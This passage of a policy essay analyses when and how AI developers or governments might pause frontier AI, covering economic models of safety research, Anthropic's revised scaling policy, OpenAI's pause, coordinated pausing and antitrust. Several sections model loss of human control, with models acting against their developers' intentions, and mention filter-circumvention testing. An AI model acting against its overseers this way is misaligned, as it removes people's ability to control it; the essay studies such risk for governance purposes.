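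The fall in probability from a pause should also be compared with what the best milder measure, such as monitoring, would achieve alone. If monitoring would achieve 0.4 points of the 0.5-point fall, the pause adds only 0.1, which the rival's progress cancels out, so the developer loses $2 billion without reducing the probability any further.

A developer can estimate its lost revenue from its accounts, but it has no comparable source for Δ*p*, which depends on how much safer researchers can make AI in a given time.

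### How a lab turns time into safety

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a lab that must spend computing power to make AI safer, whereas in Bostrom's simplest model, waiting alone makes it safer.

The lab divides its computing power among customers, capability research and safety research. The model covers the 18 months a lab at full speed needs to get from automated software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts. Progress accelerates because each AI system speeds up the research behind the next one, so the first half of the progress takes about 15 months and the second half only three.

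The danger of an irreversible loss of human control over AI comes from two sources. State hazard builds up for as long as a given level of capability exists, because every month of use gives a model more chances to act against its developers' intentions. Step hazard comes from advancing to a more capable model whose properties nobody knows yet, and it depends on how far the lab advances, not on how long that takes. Slowing down therefore leaves the total step hazard unchanged and adds state hazard, unless researchers use the time to make the models safer.

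Safety research does this by building up a stock of knowledge, *S*, which reduces both kinds of danger:

monthly hazard = (*h* + *kv*) × e<sup>−*S*</sup>

In this formula, *h* is the state hazard of the current model, *k* is the step hazard for each unit of capability gained, and *v* is the speed of the advance. During a pause, *v* is zero, so only state hazard remains. Each increase of 0.69 in *S* halves the hazard for the current model and every later one.

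At full speed, the lab uses 5% of its computing power for safety research, and a month of this research removes 8.3% of all later hazard. Adding computing power has diminishing returns. Half of the learning needs no dedicated computing power, because researchers can study models that are already in use, and the other half grows with the square root of the computing power used for it. A lab that moved all its computing power to safety would have 20 times as much for this research but would learn only 2.7 times as fast.

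### Can a regulator promise both safety and speed?

Suppose a regulator promises that the hazard will never exceed a monthly ceiling, and that no level of capability will arrive more than 12 months later than it would at full speed. The 12-month limit is set because a rival would need about a year to catch up with a leader that stopped. The regulator must make both promises before it knows how productive safety research will be.

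Gan tests whether this is possible by looking at the last and most capable model. Without any safety knowledge, its state hazard would be 2.82 a month, a rate that implies about a 94% chance of catastrophe within a month. The ceiling for the whole industry is 0.0492 a month, or about a 4.8% chance. The model's hazard is therefore about 57 times the ceiling, and it would take about 5.8 halvings to bring it down to the ceiling.

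If the lab puts all its computing power into safety research, each halving takes about 2.9 months, so it needs at least 17.2 months (calculated from unrounded figures). It has 30 months available: the 18 that development takes at full speed, plus the 12 that the deadline allows. The lab could still finish in time if safety research were only 0.57 times (17.2/30) as productive as assumed. At half the assumed productivity, it would need more than 34 months and could not keep both promises under any policy.

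A productivity of 0.57 is necessary but may not be sufficient, because the calculation assumes that all the computing power goes to safety for the full 30 months, leaving none for building the models.

### Learn, then replay

A policy called "learn then replay" comes close to this limit. For the first 12 months, the lab stops advancing and puts all its computing power into safety research. It then follows its original development path a year late. By then, its computing power has grown so much that capability research needs only an eighth of it. The rest goes to safety research until the lab finishes the last model in month 30.

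This policy keeps both promises if safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as assumed. At 0.69, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. Full-speed development has a 75% chance of catastrophe at the assumed productivity and would be riskier if research were weaker, so comparing 8% with 75% understates the policy's benefit. Between 0.57 and 0.69, Gan neither finds a policy that keeps both promises nor shows that none exists.

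Giving customers some of the spare computing power makes the policy cheaper but requires more productive research.

| Policy | Lowest productivity that keeps both promises | Five-year service value lost | Catastrophe risk at the assumed productivity |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Learn for 12 months, then put all spare computing power into safety | 0.69 | 13% | 2% |
| Learn for 7.5 months, then put 40% into safety | 1.00 | 4.1% | 8% |
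| Learn for 12 months, then put the usual 5% into safety | 1.08 | 4.7% | 9% |

Evidence about productivity is therefore valuable even before anyone builds a safer model. A regulator that can rule out productivity below the assumed level can choose the policy that loses 4.1%, while one that can rule out only productivity below 0.69 has to accept the 13% loss.

The 13% looks small partly because computing power and quality grow so fast that most of the five-year value comes late. Under the strictest policy, customers receive nothing for 30 months. The policy works only because the company's computing power keeps growing, but a company without customers would have no sales to pay for new chips. Gan assumes the growth in computing power, so the policy is more useful as a limit on what is possible than as a plan.

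Gan does not put a price on catastrophe, but the break-even rule can still be applied to these results. At the assumed productivity, the strictest policy lowers the risk by 73 percentage points. Leaving rivals aside, it is worthwhile if a catastrophe would be worse than losing about 18% of five years of services. If the risk at full speed were 5% instead of 75%, the same policy would lower it by about 4.9 points, and the catastrophe would have to be worse than losing about 2.7 times the full five years of services. A permanent loss of human control would be worse than either loss. It is harder to know whether safety research would lower the risk that much.

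### What the numbers rest on

The main inputs are judgements by the AI Futures Project, not measurements. It supplied the 18 months, the 75% risk, the three leading companies and the one year a rival would need to catch up. It also suggested that strict regulation could cut the risk to about 40%. The group said it was highly uncertain about the speed of progress and the difficulty of alignment, and offered the figures as an example. Gan chose most of the rest, including the equal split between state and step hazard.

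The assumed productivity of safety research also comes from these judgements. Gan calculated how productive research would have to be for a 12-month pause at the start to cut the risk from 75% to 40%, so the 0.57 is a fraction of a number that nobody has observed.

Gan set the ceiling so that a lab slowing down to obey it would use exactly one year of its lead, so it does not represent a level of danger that society has agreed to accept. If the risk at full speed were 5%, the matching ceiling would be 0.0018 a month instead of 0.0492, and the required productivity would still be 0.57. Surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5% to 10%. A reader who accepts those estimates can keep the argument about productivity but would expect a far smaller gain from pausing.

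Other assumptions matter more. If development takes 36 months at full speed, the required productivity falls to 0.50 and the strictest policy works at 0.59 or above, but customers lose 43% of five-year value. If half of what researchers learn stops being useful as models advance, the strictest policy requires a productivity of 1.07, above the assumed level. Learning first therefore works well only if lessons from today's models still apply to much stronger ones.

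In the worst case, where safety research achieves nothing, a rule that permanently limits capability research to 7.7% of computing power raises the risk of catastrophe by 5.4 points, because the lab spends longer at every dangerous level. A 12-month pause at the very start still lowers the risk by 4.7 points, because the early model is fairly safe to keep and the lab later has extra computing power to move through the dangerous levels faster. The same pause in month 15 raises the risk by 7.7 points. The benefit of the early pause depends on the assumption that each step is no more dangerous when the lab advances quickly. If fast steps are more dangerous, rapid progress after the pause could make the pause harmful.

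Current tests provide little evidence about which safety work is most productive. OpenAI's Astra did far better than its predecessor in the company's decoy test, but worse in the UK AI Security Institute's simulations. A large improvement on one test is therefore weak evidence that the overall danger fell by a similar amount. A better measure would be whether one safety method, applied to several generations of models, still worked on the newest in tests that its developers had not seen.

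### When should a pause begin?

In Gan's basic scenario, earlier months of pause are worth more than later ones. The value of a short pause, per month, is

*mA* − *w*

where *A* is the total hazard still ahead, *m* is roughly the share of it that a month of learning removes, and *w* is the hazard of keeping the current model for that month. At the start *A* is 1.386, which corresponds to the 75% risk, *m* is 0.086 and *w* is 0.002. A month of pause therefore removes about 0.117 of hazard and lowers the chance of catastrophe by about three percentage points. By month 15.9, waiting does more harm than good, because the current model is dangerous to keep and there is less hazard ahead to prevent.

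A later pause can still be better if stronger models help researchers learn faster, or if early lessons go out of date. Suppose that by the end, safety research becomes three times as productive and half of the knowledge is lost. The best time to start a 12-month pause then moves from the beginning to month 9.2, and the pause lowers the risk by 47.9 points instead of 44.8.

If the regulator has also promised a ceiling and a deadline, the pause must pass three checks:

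- It must begin before the hazard exceeds the ceiling, and the model that the lab keeps during the pause must itself be below the ceiling.
- It must teach researchers enough to keep every later model below the ceiling.
- It must be no longer than the lead over the rival.

These checks can leave a narrow range of workable starting dates. With the same assumptions about faster learning and fading knowledge, but a looser ceiling of 0.15 a month, a 12-month pause works only if it starts between months 13.5 and 15.8. An earlier pause produces too little knowledge. A later one may produce more per month, but by then the lab has exceeded the ceiling, and new knowledge cannot undo a risk that people have already faced. With the original ceiling of 0.0492, no starting date works. Even an immediate pause would have to last 35.5 months, nearly three times the lead.

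A window of about ten weeks would also be too short for slow evaluations such as the 2025 trial of laboratory novices. A regulator that wanted to pause development late, when safety research is most productive, would need fast tests and a pause order ready to issue.

### What rivals add to the risk

The deadline is a simple stand-in for a rival. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, adds a rival country that is six months behind and learns partly from the leader. The rival must initially get 81% of its progress from the leader's ideas for the model to match the AI Futures Project's estimate that catching up would take a year. The 81% is inferred from that estimate, so it is not evidence of how much real companies copy.

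In this model, if the rival keeps racing, a monthly risk ceiling can make the leader safer but the world less safe. So can a rule that lets labs use only older models for AI research. Both slow the leader mainly near the end, when the rival can catch up at a very dangerous level of capability. Requiring labs to reserve minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety research spreads the delay more evenly. The added risk to the world partly reflects an assumption that the rival's safety research is only half as productive as the leader's. If the rival were as careful as the leader, its progress would add less risk.

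The danger from rivals also grows with the length of a pause, even if both countries agree to stop. Each can keep buying chips, so the longer the pause has lasted, the faster a country that secretly restarts can advance. At the start of the pause, the trailing country would need 12 months to reach the leader's level. After two years it would need less than six, which leaves the other country less time to notice and respond. In Gan's example, a voluntary agreement stops being sustainable after 18.9 months, or after 31.8 months if monitoring costs half as much.

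Rivals may also choose to slow down. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that care only about their own profits. A safety threshold rises at a steady speed, and any company that pushes capability above it exposes both to a disaster that would end their profits. If the danger is low, both race. If it is moderate, either racing or mutual restraint can last, and if it is high, racing no longer makes sense for either company. Faster safety progress also favours restraint, because companies can then advance faster while staying below the threshold.

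A bad evaluation result could therefore reduce the harm from rivals if they saw it and it convinced them that the danger was high. A developer that pauses in secret gives up this possible benefit. Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain when companies can hide what their internal models can do, since a company could then build a large lead before its rival could respond.

### Speed limits and gradual adoption

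*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) starts from what people learn about a technology over time, rather than from how safety research reduces its danger. It considers a company that discovers some dangers only by scaling up the technology, which it can't reverse, and others only by waiting, which delays the benefits. The company may know more than the regulator and be too willing to take risks, either because it keeps a large share of the gains or because other people suffer most of the harm.

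The best response in their model is an adaptive speed limit. In each period the regulator caps the level the technology may reach, and it revises the cap as evidence arrives. A pause is a period in which the permitted increase is zero. The company may go slower than the limit, but it will do so only if it has learned something worrying or sees value in waiting for more information. Society benefits from that extra caution because the company is more willing to take risks than society is.

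Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that this policy guarantees the best worst-case result, whatever the company privately learns. Among policies with that guarantee, it is the only one a regulator would never have reason to abandon partway through. The proof still holds if waiting also gives people time to reduce the harm, for example by developing vaccines. The result supports pauses that end or continue according to new evidence over pauses of fixed length. But the proof gives only the form of the rule, so a regulator would still have to estimate the benefits and harms at each level of capability to choose the actual limit.

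Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, ask how quickly an economy should adopt a new technology that raises growth but might cause a disaster. If it does, some industries that have adopted the technology cannot switch back. Every year without a disaster makes one seem less likely, so it is best to start with the least dangerous uses, expand slowly and speed up later.

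In their example, the technology has a 20% chance of being disastrous, and a disaster would take an average of 20 years to appear. Half of the industries using it would be unable to stop, and the annual damage in each would be between one and five times its output. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the technology raises growth from 2% to 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it raises growth to 3.8%.

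In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a better technology should spread more slowly. They assume that more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, so faster growth also means a worse disaster. A short delay also matters less when the benefits will keep growing for a long time. The result reverses if the damage is small compared with what the technology produces.

This model is a stronger argument for restricting dangerous uses than for stopping training. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a regulator can improve on a free market by letting low-risk industries adopt the technology while others wait. They assume that society learns about the danger at the same rate no matter how many industries use the technology. If people learn to use AI safely by using it, as Koh and Sanguanmoo allow, there is more reason to let a few industries start early.

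### Who gains, and who loses?

None of these models was designed to judge the evaluations that developers have failed so far. The catastrophe in Gan's model is a loss of control, whereas tests of hacking and biological skills mostly measure what people could do with an AI model. To apply Gan's method to misuse, an analyst would have to count patches and vaccines as protection, and use the time until attackers have the capability instead of the time until a rival catches up. Gan also assumes that assessors can measure the hazard and that labs obey the rules, but a real regulator would rely on tests that can miss a dangerous AI model or flag a safe one.

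The most important omission is unequal access. Gan treats all customers as one group, and Acemoglu and Lensman describe the public as a single household. Koh and Sanguanmoo give society one overall payoff, while Fudenberg and Koh count only the companies' profits. In all of them, a large software company's gain can offset an equal loss to a rural hospital.

Counting such losses separately can change the answer. In the worked example, delay costs $2 billion and the pause has a net gain of $2 billion. Suppose half of the delay's cost falls on poorer people, to whom each dollar matters three times as much. The delay then does as much harm as a $4 billion loss spread evenly, and the net gain disappears. The adjustment can also favour a pause, because an attack may do most harm to organisations that cannot afford good security.

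A release hold makes the problem worse, because the total cost of delay can look small while the developer and its partners keep using the model. Timing also matters, because although Gan's customers lose 13% of five-year value on average, a small business that fails during the 30 months without service gets none of the later gains. Anyone using the break-even rule should therefore work out who bears each cost before adding them up.

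## Can a single developer bind itself to pause?

A developer that has just built a dangerous model is badly placed to judge whether pausing is worthwhile, because it would bear much of the loss and its rivals are close behind. Some companies tried to deal with this by deciding in advance what would make them stop. Anthropic made the best-known promise of this kind in 2023 and withdrew it in February 2026, five months before OpenAI paused on its own.

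### The appeal of promising early

If-then commitments are easy to accept because they delay nothing until a danger appears. In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels, with higher levels for more capable models. It described the nearest levels in detail and left the later ones largely blank, hoping to fill them in when it knew more. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* (2026) quotes the resulting clause, under which the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if Anthropic's scaling outstrips its ability to follow its safety procedures.

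*RSPs are pauses done right* (Hubinger, 2023), an early defence by an Anthropic researcher who had helped to draft the policy, argued that anyone who wants a pause must have some idea of what should end it, and should press companies to write that condition into their policies. Hubinger also argued that companies and governments would agree to strict terms for models that did not exist yet, because they give up possible future gains more readily than present ones. People who doubted that AI would ever become dangerous could agree too, since they would expect the terms never to apply. Once most companies had signed up, it would be fairly simple for governments to compel the rest.

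Hubinger acknowledged that researchers could test whether a model was able to do something dangerous, but had no reliable test of whether it would try. The plan therefore could not specify the condition for resuming work on the most dangerous models until somebody invented such a test. One reader replied that a good policy would name the tests, the scores that counted as failure and the response to each. Another disliked the word "scaling" in the title because it implies that scaling will continue, just as "responsible fishing policy" implies that fishing will.

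Anthropic's policy also allowed exceptions to its promise to pause. According to GovAI, the first version let the company loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer being close to causing a global catastrophe. The exception in the second version, from October 2024, was much broader and made the promise depend on what competitors did. Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections, but it would then have to make the case for regulation to the US government.

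### Why Anthropic withdrew the promise

In its explanation of version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic credits the old policy with pushing it to build better filters against requests for help with weapons, and with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks within months. Anthropic had also hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but this mostly did not happen.

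One reason was that the thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. In biology, for example, quick tests could no longer show that the risk was low but were too weak to show that it was high. Anthropic added safeguards anyway, but its uncertainty weakened its case when it asked others to do the same.

Governments were also more interested in competitiveness and growth than in safety. Some of the later safeguards were more than any one company could achieve alone. RAND describes the highest of its five security levels, meant to keep out the most capable state attackers, as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined its own higher levels loosely enough to meet them, but thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy. It also argued that a careful company that stops alone may let less careful ones take the lead.

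GovAI reports another reason. Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a high threshold, because doing so would have triggered very expensive safeguards or even a pause. This is a serious defect in any pause clause, because evaluators have to use judgement and the clause gives their employer a stake in their conclusion. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, but it admitted that ruling this out required more subjective assessments than it would like.

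Version 3.0 replaced the clause with two kinds of publication. In a Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic sets goals and publicly grades its progress toward them. In Risk Reports, due every three to six months, it assesses the overall danger from its models, including some it uses only internally. If Anthropic decides to go ahead largely because competitors pose similar risks, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the report. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards.

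The Roadmap has produced some results. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that in October the company finished an automated system for finding ways around its biological-weapons filters, almost three months early. But Anthropic chose the goal and judged whether it had been met. Falling short would have caused the company some embarrassment, whereas under the old clause a missing safeguard was supposed to stop training.

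### When Anthropic still promises to delay

Anthropic's current policy, version 3.4, still contains two promises of delay. Both apply to "highly capable" models, defined as those that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that have plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress by contributing to research.

Anthropic will delay such a model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. This delay lasts until Anthropic can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is close to having one, can make the same strong argument. It must then match their precautions before continuing.

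These conditions don't cover the most likely situation, in which several companies are equally advanced and at least one is careless. Anthropic would have no lead to give up by pausing, and a single careless rival would release it from its promise to match the others.

Anthropic's promise to delay also doesn't cover hacking. GovAI notes that version 3.0 dropped its references to cyber operations, which the old policy had listed only as a capability under assessment. A result like Astra's, which led OpenAI to restrict its internal work, would therefore not trigger the promised delay.

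In an April 2026 revision, Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. Under the current policy, it would also "strongly consider" pausing in cases the two promises do not cover. In July it narrowed the threshold for automated research. The threshold is not crossed if AI tools greatly speed up research but other factors offset this and overall progress stays constant.

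Anthropic postponed its next pretraining run in November. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that it also paused the general release of new advanced models. Amodei presents these steps as voluntary. More formal rules may follow, since *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the October Roadmap includes a plan for a policy framework on the speed of AI research.

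### Was it a broken promise?

Many people had read the 2023 clause as binding. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, accepts that Anthropic is responsible for that reading. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he says it was easy to get the impression that the company was "binding [itself] to the mast", like Odysseus. He points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and had long warned in the text that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

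In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi credits Anthropic with announcing the policy change before it needed to use it. But he argues that the company broke promises people had relied on, and so made later agreements harder, both among AI companies and with governments.

The escape clause is a good defense against the charge that Anthropic violated its written policy. It does little to restore trust because, as GovAI observes, the company had not corrected people who thought the promise was firmer than it was. Anyone offered a similar promise today has good reason to check it for exceptions first.

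GovAI's reaction was rather negative at first but became more favourable. In its view, Anthropic could otherwise have kept the promise and fallen behind, or kept it and used the escape clause, which would have tempted the company to understate how much risk it was adding. GovAI thinks it was better to drop the promise openly. It still sees a real loss, because an actual pause would have been a credible sign of danger, while a report acknowledging unacceptable risk and then justifying going ahead would attract much less attention.

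Karnofsky doubts that a pause by Anthropic alone would have alerted people to the danger. He expected that, in the political climate of early 2026, it would make Anthropic look deluded and help its rivals raise money and recruit staff. OpenAI's pause that summer suggests he was too pessimistic. It did not discredit the company, and by September the heads of several AI companies were publicly supporting a slowdown. But OpenAI could point to a real attack on another company, and a developer with only an ambiguous test score might fare worse.

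GovAI also argued in March that a company which blames a collective problem should push harder for regulation to solve it. Amodei's November proposals for legislation partly answer that criticism. Other suggestions would have been easy to adopt immediately, such as requiring the board to approve the release of any model above a certain capability level.

### What other companies promise

Anthropic's old clause was among the strongest in the industry. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 companies' policies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion was a clear policy of putting development on hold whenever the required safeguards were not ready. The highest score on it was 50%, and the four companies that reached it had made the following promises.

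| Company | Promise | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Halt further development at Critical capability thresholds | Does not cover withdrawing a model already in use |
| Anthropic, before version 3.0 | Pause training of more capable models | Weaker wording on models already released |
| Meta | Stop development if safeguards fail | Applies only if the model "uniquely" makes an attack possible |
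| xAI | "May" temporarily shut a system down | Leaves the decision open, even if the risk is unjustifiable |

The other eight companies scored 25% or less. Many frameworks use phrases such as "may consider", and executives usually have the final decision.

One company's standards can depend on another's. Meta's promise does not apply if a rival has already released a model that makes the same attack possible, because Meta's model is then no longer unique. Google DeepMind's third framework also allows the company to justify releasing a model by comparing its risks with those of competitors' models. If several companies reason this way, each release of a dangerous model makes the next one easier to justify.

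Developers have also weakened their promises in smaller ways. Stelling and colleagues compared the February and August 2025 versions of xAI's framework and found that the company had changed "would" to "may" throughout, without explaining why. They scored only written policies, so a company with a vague policy may still behave well.

The law does little to make a developer keep its own commitments, so they last only as long as its leaders want them to. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own published framework, but nobody yet knows what would count as a violation. A frontier developer can easily afford that sum, and it can also rewrite the framework before breaking it. Anthropic, for example, needs only its board's approval, in consultation with the Trust, to change its policy.

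### Why pausing alone is hard

A small example shows why developers might stop wanting to pause. Suppose two developers, A and B, have each found the same dangerous capability. The table gives the value of each outcome in arbitrary units, with A's value first.

| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---:|---:|
| **A pauses** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A continues** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Companies A and B both prefer a joint pause, worth 3 to each, to a race, worth 1 to each. But whatever B does, A gains one more unit by continuing than by pausing. The same is true for B, so they race. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Exchanging promises does not solve it, because each company would gain by breaking its word.

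The danger may be great enough to change the payoffs. Suppose a company that continues alone gets 2 units instead of 4, because a catastrophe would ruin it too. Each company now wants to pause if the other does. If A thinks B will pause with probability *q*, pausing is worth 3*q* to A on average and continuing is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + *q*. Pausing is therefore better for A if *q* is above one half.

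Trust or a believable promise to match competitors' safety measures can solve this version of the problem, but the problem gets harder with more companies. If one holdout would spoil the pause, and each of four rivals has an independent 80% chance of joining, the chance that all four join is only 41%. A company that needs better than even odds would keep developing, even though it expects each rival to join.

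Karnofsky thinks the situation in early 2026 did not fit the prisoner's dilemma, because some companies not far behind the frontier would have seen a rival's pause as an opportunity instead of a warning. Such a company may not want a joint pause, even a binding one. Semafor reports that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

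OpenAI then did so. The example can explain this if we also assume that insecure systems lower A's value from continuing by 2 units whatever B does, through further break-ins, lawsuits and lost customers. In the first table, that value falls from 4 to 2 if B pauses, and from 1 to −1 if B continues. Pausing is now better for A in both cases, while B, which has no such problem, continues. This is roughly what happened in August, when Anthropic said its own guardrails made a similar pause unnecessary.

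OpenAI's pause therefore shows that a company can sometimes slow down alone, but it was an easy case. The company was repairing its own systems, stopped for only weeks, and kept most of its computing power in use. Anthropic's old policy might have required far more. Karnofsky believed that protecting models from state-backed thieves within about two years would have required pausing development, potentially for years, or making an equally large sacrifice. Anthropic's six-week delay is better evidence of restraint for its own sake because no incident prompted it, but it was also short.

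Written promises explain little of this behaviour. OpenAI had promised to halt development at the Critical threshold but stopped only part of its work on Astra. Anthropic had withdrawn its promise but still delayed a training run. Potential losses seem to have influenced each company more than its promises did, though two companies are too few to be sure.

### Coordinated pausing

If pausing alone is the problem, companies could agree to pause together. Alaga and Schuett (2023), in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed a scheme with five steps:

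1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. When a model fails, its developer stops training it. The developer also pauses the development and release of similar models, restricts access to those already in use, and stops publishing related research.
3. Other developers learn of the result and do the same with their own similar models.
4. The developer isolates the failed model, finds out why it failed, and adds safeguards.
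5. Work resumes when the model reaches a safety threshold, which might be stricter than the one that triggered the pause.

In a survey of 51 experts that Alaga and Schuett cite, 93% agreed that leading laboratories should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Deciding who should run the scheme is harder, and Alaga and Schuett describe four versions.

| Version | Who enforces the pause | Who decides when it ends |
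|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Nobody; public pressure and whistleblowers | Each developer |
| Agreement between developers | The developers, through contractual penalties | The developers together |
| Shared auditor | The auditor | The auditor |
| Legal requirement | A regulator | The regulator |

Alaga and Schuett like the voluntary version least, because a single company that ignores it could cause severe harm. Contracts are stronger, but a company can break one and pay the penalty. They think a shared auditor is the best mix of benefit and feasibility in the near term. The auditor would test every company's models to the same standard and could pass on a warning without the companies talking to each other. They want the law to require pauses eventually.

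Astra's evaluation shows how far the industry was from such a scheme in 2026. OpenAI tested the model, restricted some of its own work and published a warning, which roughly covers the first two steps and the start of the third, but other developers did not have to respond.

A full response would also have hurt defenders. Claude Mythos Preview could already build exploits, so it would probably have counted as similar, and Anthropic would have had to restrict access to it. The members of Project Glasswing would have lost the tool they were using to find flaws. A scheme for cyber capabilities therefore needs an exception for defenders.

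Companies might also abuse the scheme. A company could exaggerate a result to make its competitors pause, either to protect its lead or to gain time to catch up. Alaga and Schuett suggest transparent testing and protection for whistleblowers, which would make such abuse riskier. They were less worried about Chinese companies catching up, partly because they thought those companies had little incentive to build frontier models. That judgement looks poor in hindsight, given how close Chinese open-weight models had come to the frontier by the end of 2026.

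### The antitrust obstacle

Any agreement between developers to pause is risky under competition law, because rivals that jointly delay better products can look like a cartel. Section 1 of the Sherman Act in the United States and Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union both prohibit agreements that restrict competition. Alaga and Schuett warn that American courts may not accept public safety as a defence.

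They suggest several ways to reduce the risk. Each company could make its own commitment without discussing it with the others, and could report a dangerous capability without mentioning any plan to pause. An auditor or regulator could pass on the warnings. Companies should avoid limits on price or output that would raise their profits, and should not punish companies that refuse to take part.

Even public statements can lead to litigation. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). Separate statements of support are weak evidence of an agreement, since people can reach the same view independently. But the suit gives company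 lawyers a reason to discourage the open discussion that any joint pause would need.

Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver covering talks about safety, while Altman had said that safety work did not have to wait for one. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), most of the antitrust experts who answered the question opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

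Their caution is reasonable, because a broad exemption could protect ordinary collusion between companies that already dominate the market. Guidance would probably be enough for sharing test results and security methods, but it is less likely to be enough for a joint halt to training, because a regulator's promise not to sue does not stop customers from suing. A law that required the halt would give companies a much stronger defence, since each would be obeying the government rather than an agreement with its rivals.

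## What form of pause fits which finding?

Before a law could order a halt, someone would have to decide which result triggers it, which work stops and what evidence lets the work resume. By December 2026, companies and researchers had published several competing answers. Most of these were designed for the danger of AI building its own successors, so they fit findings about hacking or biological weapons less well.

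### What the July letter asked for

The *Pacing the Frontier* letter of 28 July 2026 gave the debate its name. The employees who signed it wanted the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". IFP, which counts more than 1,300 signatures, says the letter makes three claims: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that this would be seriously risky, and that an option to slow down is a good response. IFP sees empirical support for the first claim. For example, the length of software tasks that models can complete has doubled about every seven months. The other two claims rely more on qualitative arguments.

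The letter's signatories asked for the ability to slow down but did not say when to use it. Leaving that out probably made the letter easier to sign, but a developer with a bad test result gets no guidance from it.

The policy writer Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, expects politicians to slow AI down eventually, and to use a crude method, such as shutting a laboratory or two, if nobody has prepared a better one. He describes three kinds of mechanism. Input limits reduce the resources, mainly computing power, that go into improving models. Safety gates stop development until a model meets a standard. Speed limits allow only a certain amount of progress in a given time. A failed evaluation leads most naturally to a safety gate, because both concern a particular model. The other mechanisms can apply even if no model has failed an evaluation.

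### The AI Futures Project's four options

About a week after the letter, the AI Futures Project published four options. The simplest is a full pause on improving frontier models. The group thinks the government could impose one almost immediately, but sees it as a stopgap until officials have a rule that lets training resume.

The next option is a set of compute minimums, with about 70% of each company's computing power reserved for customers and 25% for safety research. Auditors would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, since much work is both. The group would therefore make companies publish the code and results from the safety share, with limited exceptions. A company that used this share to improve its models would pay the whole cost and hand the benefits to its competitors. The safety share would start at about 5%, so that little would be lost if companies misused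 all of it. Companies would also have to stop training on customers' data and stop buying AI-generated data from outside, or the work done for customers could help build the next model.

An age limit would let companies use a model for AI research only if it had finished training about nine months earlier. The rule makes little difference if models improve slowly, because a nine-month-old model is then nearly as good as a new one, but it slows progress a great deal if they improve quickly. People who doubt that AI will greatly accelerate its own development therefore have less reason to oppose the rule. Fixed compute minimums add most of their extra time while models are still fairly weak, when the group thinks time is worth less.

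The last option is a risk limit. Outside assessors with employee-level access would estimate the chance that each company causes an existential catastrophe in the coming period, and the government would cap that chance at, say, 1% a month. A company could stay under the cap in whatever way was cheapest, for instance by switching to a safer algorithm that needs ten times the computing power.

The group called the risk limit its best guess at the ideal rule, but its researchers have since come to oppose using anything similar for now. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) argues that nobody yet knows how to show convincingly that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe, and that auditors under pressure to let work continue would probably approve dangerous models. Westover would start with a six-month age limit or a cap on research computing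 power.

He also points out that a safety gate discourages companies from running tests in which a model might misbehave, such as cyber evaluations. Every rule that ties a pause to a test result has this problem, because a company that must stop if it finds something has a reason not to test. Compulsory testing by outsiders would remove much of that incentive.

### Is 1% a month the right limit?

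The AI Futures Project offers 1% as an example but doesn't show how it reached the figure. It starts from the same assumptions as Gan: 18 months of development at full speed, three frontier companies, and a 75% chance of catastrophe that a risk limit might cut to about 40%. The group says this means an average of roughly 1% a month for each company.

If three companies each carry an independent 1% risk of catastrophe every month for *n* months, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.99<sup>3*n*</sup>. Over 18 months this is 42%, close to the stated 40%. But development takes 18 months at full speed, and the rule is supposed to slow it down. If the companies also used the year that China would need to catch up, the dangerous period would last 30 months.

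| Length of the dangerous period | Total risk at 1% a month per company | Monthly limit per company for a total of 40% |
|---|---:|---:|
| 18 months | 42% | 0.94% |
| 30 months | 60% | 0.57% |

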